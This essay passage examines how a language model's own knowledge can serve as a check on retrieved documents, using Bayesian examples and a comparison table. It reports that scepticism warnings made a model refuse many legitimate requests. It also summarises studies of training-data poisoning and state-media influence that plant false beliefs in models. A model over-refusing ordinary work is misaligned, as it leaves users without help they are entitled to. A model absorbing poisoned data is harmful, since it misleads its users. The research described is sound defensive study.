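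The scoring was strict because a model had to answer four versions of each question, two of them reversed. For example, if the fact is that a band first played at a certain club, the reversed question gives the club and asks for the band. Checking a document may be easier, since the model only has to recognise a right answer. In multiple-choice tests, the models did at least about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, though nearly all of them did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer unaided.

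Wikipedia's subjects are fairly prominent by the standards of the web. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on questions at seven levels of obscurity, including the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. GPT-5.5 averaged 82.6% across the levels and scored 67.4% at the sixth. At the seventh, the best models reached only about 22–28%, and some of their correct answers were probably guesses. Among open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the average, but newer models did not do detectably better than older ones of the same size. Better training methods alone may therefore do little to help models recall the most obscure facts.

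This weakness is easy to predict from a subject's popularity. Mallen and colleagues built a system that looked up a subject only if its popularity was below a threshold. It improved accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. A system could also use popularity to decide when to discount a model's objection to a document.

Asking a closely related model is a weak check because, as Li found, such models often give the same wrong answers on rare facts. Li used these shared errors to identify related models, much as Dong and colleagues used shared errors to detect copying between bookshops.

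### When memory and search share a source

A model's agreement with a page can be strong evidence that the page is right, even on an obscure subject, because the two would rarely arrive at the same wrong answer by chance. Suppose a model answers a quarter of questions correctly and otherwise gives one of 100 equally likely wrong answers. Its answer is then about 33 times as likely to match the page's when the page is right (a probability of 0.25) as when the page is wrong (0.0075).

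That calculation assumes that the model and the page are independent. But both draw on the web, so source dependence is a problem here too, because the model's memory may be another copy of the page's claim. Suppose that when the page is wrong, there is a 10% chance that the same false claim was in the model's training data and that the model would repeat it. The likelihood ratio of a match then falls from 33 to about 2.3.

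The same state media outlets can reach a model through both its training data and the documents it retrieves. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models. When a model retrieved a country's state media, its answers about territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. A model also trained on those outlets might treat the match between their articles and its own knowledge as confirmation.

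This risk depends heavily on the language. State media, including independent broadcasters such as the BBC, supplied 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of its Uyghur pages and 7.8% of its Belarusian ones. Among the English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the recent rise came from independent publishers blocking web crawlers.

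*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a training collection matched text from state-coordinated media. The share was as much as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, the researchers acknowledge that no single study of theirs could prove their claim about commercial models, but they argue that the studies are convincing together.

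Small amounts of false text in training data can also affect a model's factual answers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on a well-known training dataset. Models were more likely to repeat medical errors when false medical text made up 0.001% of the training data.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, but police had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. When passages from the posts made up 1.76% of a model's additional training text, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires said people had been arrested for arson. The count was 1 of 36 after training on neutral text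 and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a test that searched for that number would have missed the other 8.

Later training on the truth doesn't always undo the damage. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then trained them on the true ones. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But when a program tried to pick each country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's yes-or-no answers to questions about groups of cities, it was right just 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. It was right 88.4% of the time with models that got the same extra training but had never learned the false capitals, and 82.7% of the time with models that had learned the false statements alongside true ones instead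 of in place of them. A model that answers a direct question correctly may therefore still misjudge a document that depends on the same fact.

Labelling false text during training may not be enough either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models came to believe false documents even when a notice at the top said that the document was synthetic and meant to make them believe something false. They did not come to believe the documents when they were also told during training to pretend that the document was true. This casts some doubt on Ahdritz and Kleiman's proposal to include source metadata from the start of training, although a model that had seen such metadata throughout might learn to use it better.

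Agreement between a page and the model's own knowledge still has some value. A well-known fact appears on many pages by different authors, so a few false pages are less likely to outweigh them. A training cutoff can also help, because a page that someone plants after it can't have influenced the model. The clone of the Ukrainian news site appeared in September 2026, so a model that finished training that spring learned nothing from it. Such a model's knowledge is useless for checking recent news, but it can be a fairly independent check on new false claims about older facts.

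### Beliefs that documents can't correct

Judging documents by the model's own knowledge can become circular. If the model treats a document as unreliable because it contradicts a belief, no document can correct that belief. Under the odds rule, two independent sources with r = 0.8 that disagree with an answer the model is 90% sure of are enough to overturn it. If the model instead lowers each source's r to 0.5 for disagreeing, every likelihood ratio is 1, and its confidence stays at 0.9 however many sources it reads.

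A model is right to trust a source somewhat less when the source contradicts a firm belief. For example, an unrated source might be equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. If it contradicts an answer the model is 90% sure of, the chance that it is the more reliable kind falls from 50% to 26%, and its expected reliability falls to 61%. The model should use this lower figure to judge the source's next claim about something else. Using it to judge the claim that caused the drop counts the model's prior twice, which lowers that claim's probability from the correct 21% to 15%.

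General warnings to be sceptical can cause a similar problem. In Kanaan and colleagues' experiment, a warning about misinformation reduced the share of false notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate requests the model carried out from 89% to 48%. In their separate test of credibility ratings, even an unrelated message made Llama 3.1 8B more sceptical without making it noticeably better at telling the two groups of items apart. In Kubsch's terms, such a message changes the criterion but not the sensitivity.

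One way around this problem is to use the model's confidence to decide how much more evidence to seek, not what to answer. Mallen and colleagues built an early version, which used popularity only to decide whether to search. A model that finds a page surprising could likewise open it, check its date and look for another source. If independent sources are right 80% of the time, a contrary claim that starts at a probability of 0.5 needs three supporting sources to pass 0.95. One that starts at 0.1 needs four, and one that starts at 0.01 needs six. A confident model would be harder to persuade, but documents could still change its answer.

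Searching for more sources works only if further evidence exists. There may not be four independent sources on a bridge closure, for example, and if the search finds too few, the model's prior affects the verdict. A model could also stop searching as soon as it finds a page that agrees with its prior. Developers can limit this by fixing the stopping rule before the search starts and having the model report an unresolved conflict instead of choosing a side.

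### Which check has something to work with

A model's own knowledge can fail as a check on disputed facts, even old ones, because the model may remember only one version. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,094 questions on which reputable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Without searching, the best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave all the documented answers to only 52.4% of the questions, and some but not all of them to another 45.3%. Models were more likely to leave out a version when far fewer documents supported it. A model that remembers only one date could reject an accurate page for giving the other.

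The table compares the evidence available to each kind of check. The question about Ostrey Bridge is recent and rare, so nearly all the useful evidence is in the sources.

| Type of question | Example | Model's own knowledge | Information about sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and common | The capital of France | Strong | Usually available but seldom needed |
| Stable and rare | The year a small journal was founded | Patchy, and better after reasoning | Useful if the claim leads back to an identifiable origin |
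| Recent | Who runs a company today | Little beyond how often such facts change | The main check, if the model opens the page and reads its date |
| Disputed | Mother Teresa's date of birth | Often only the most common version | Can show who supports each version, but not always which is right |
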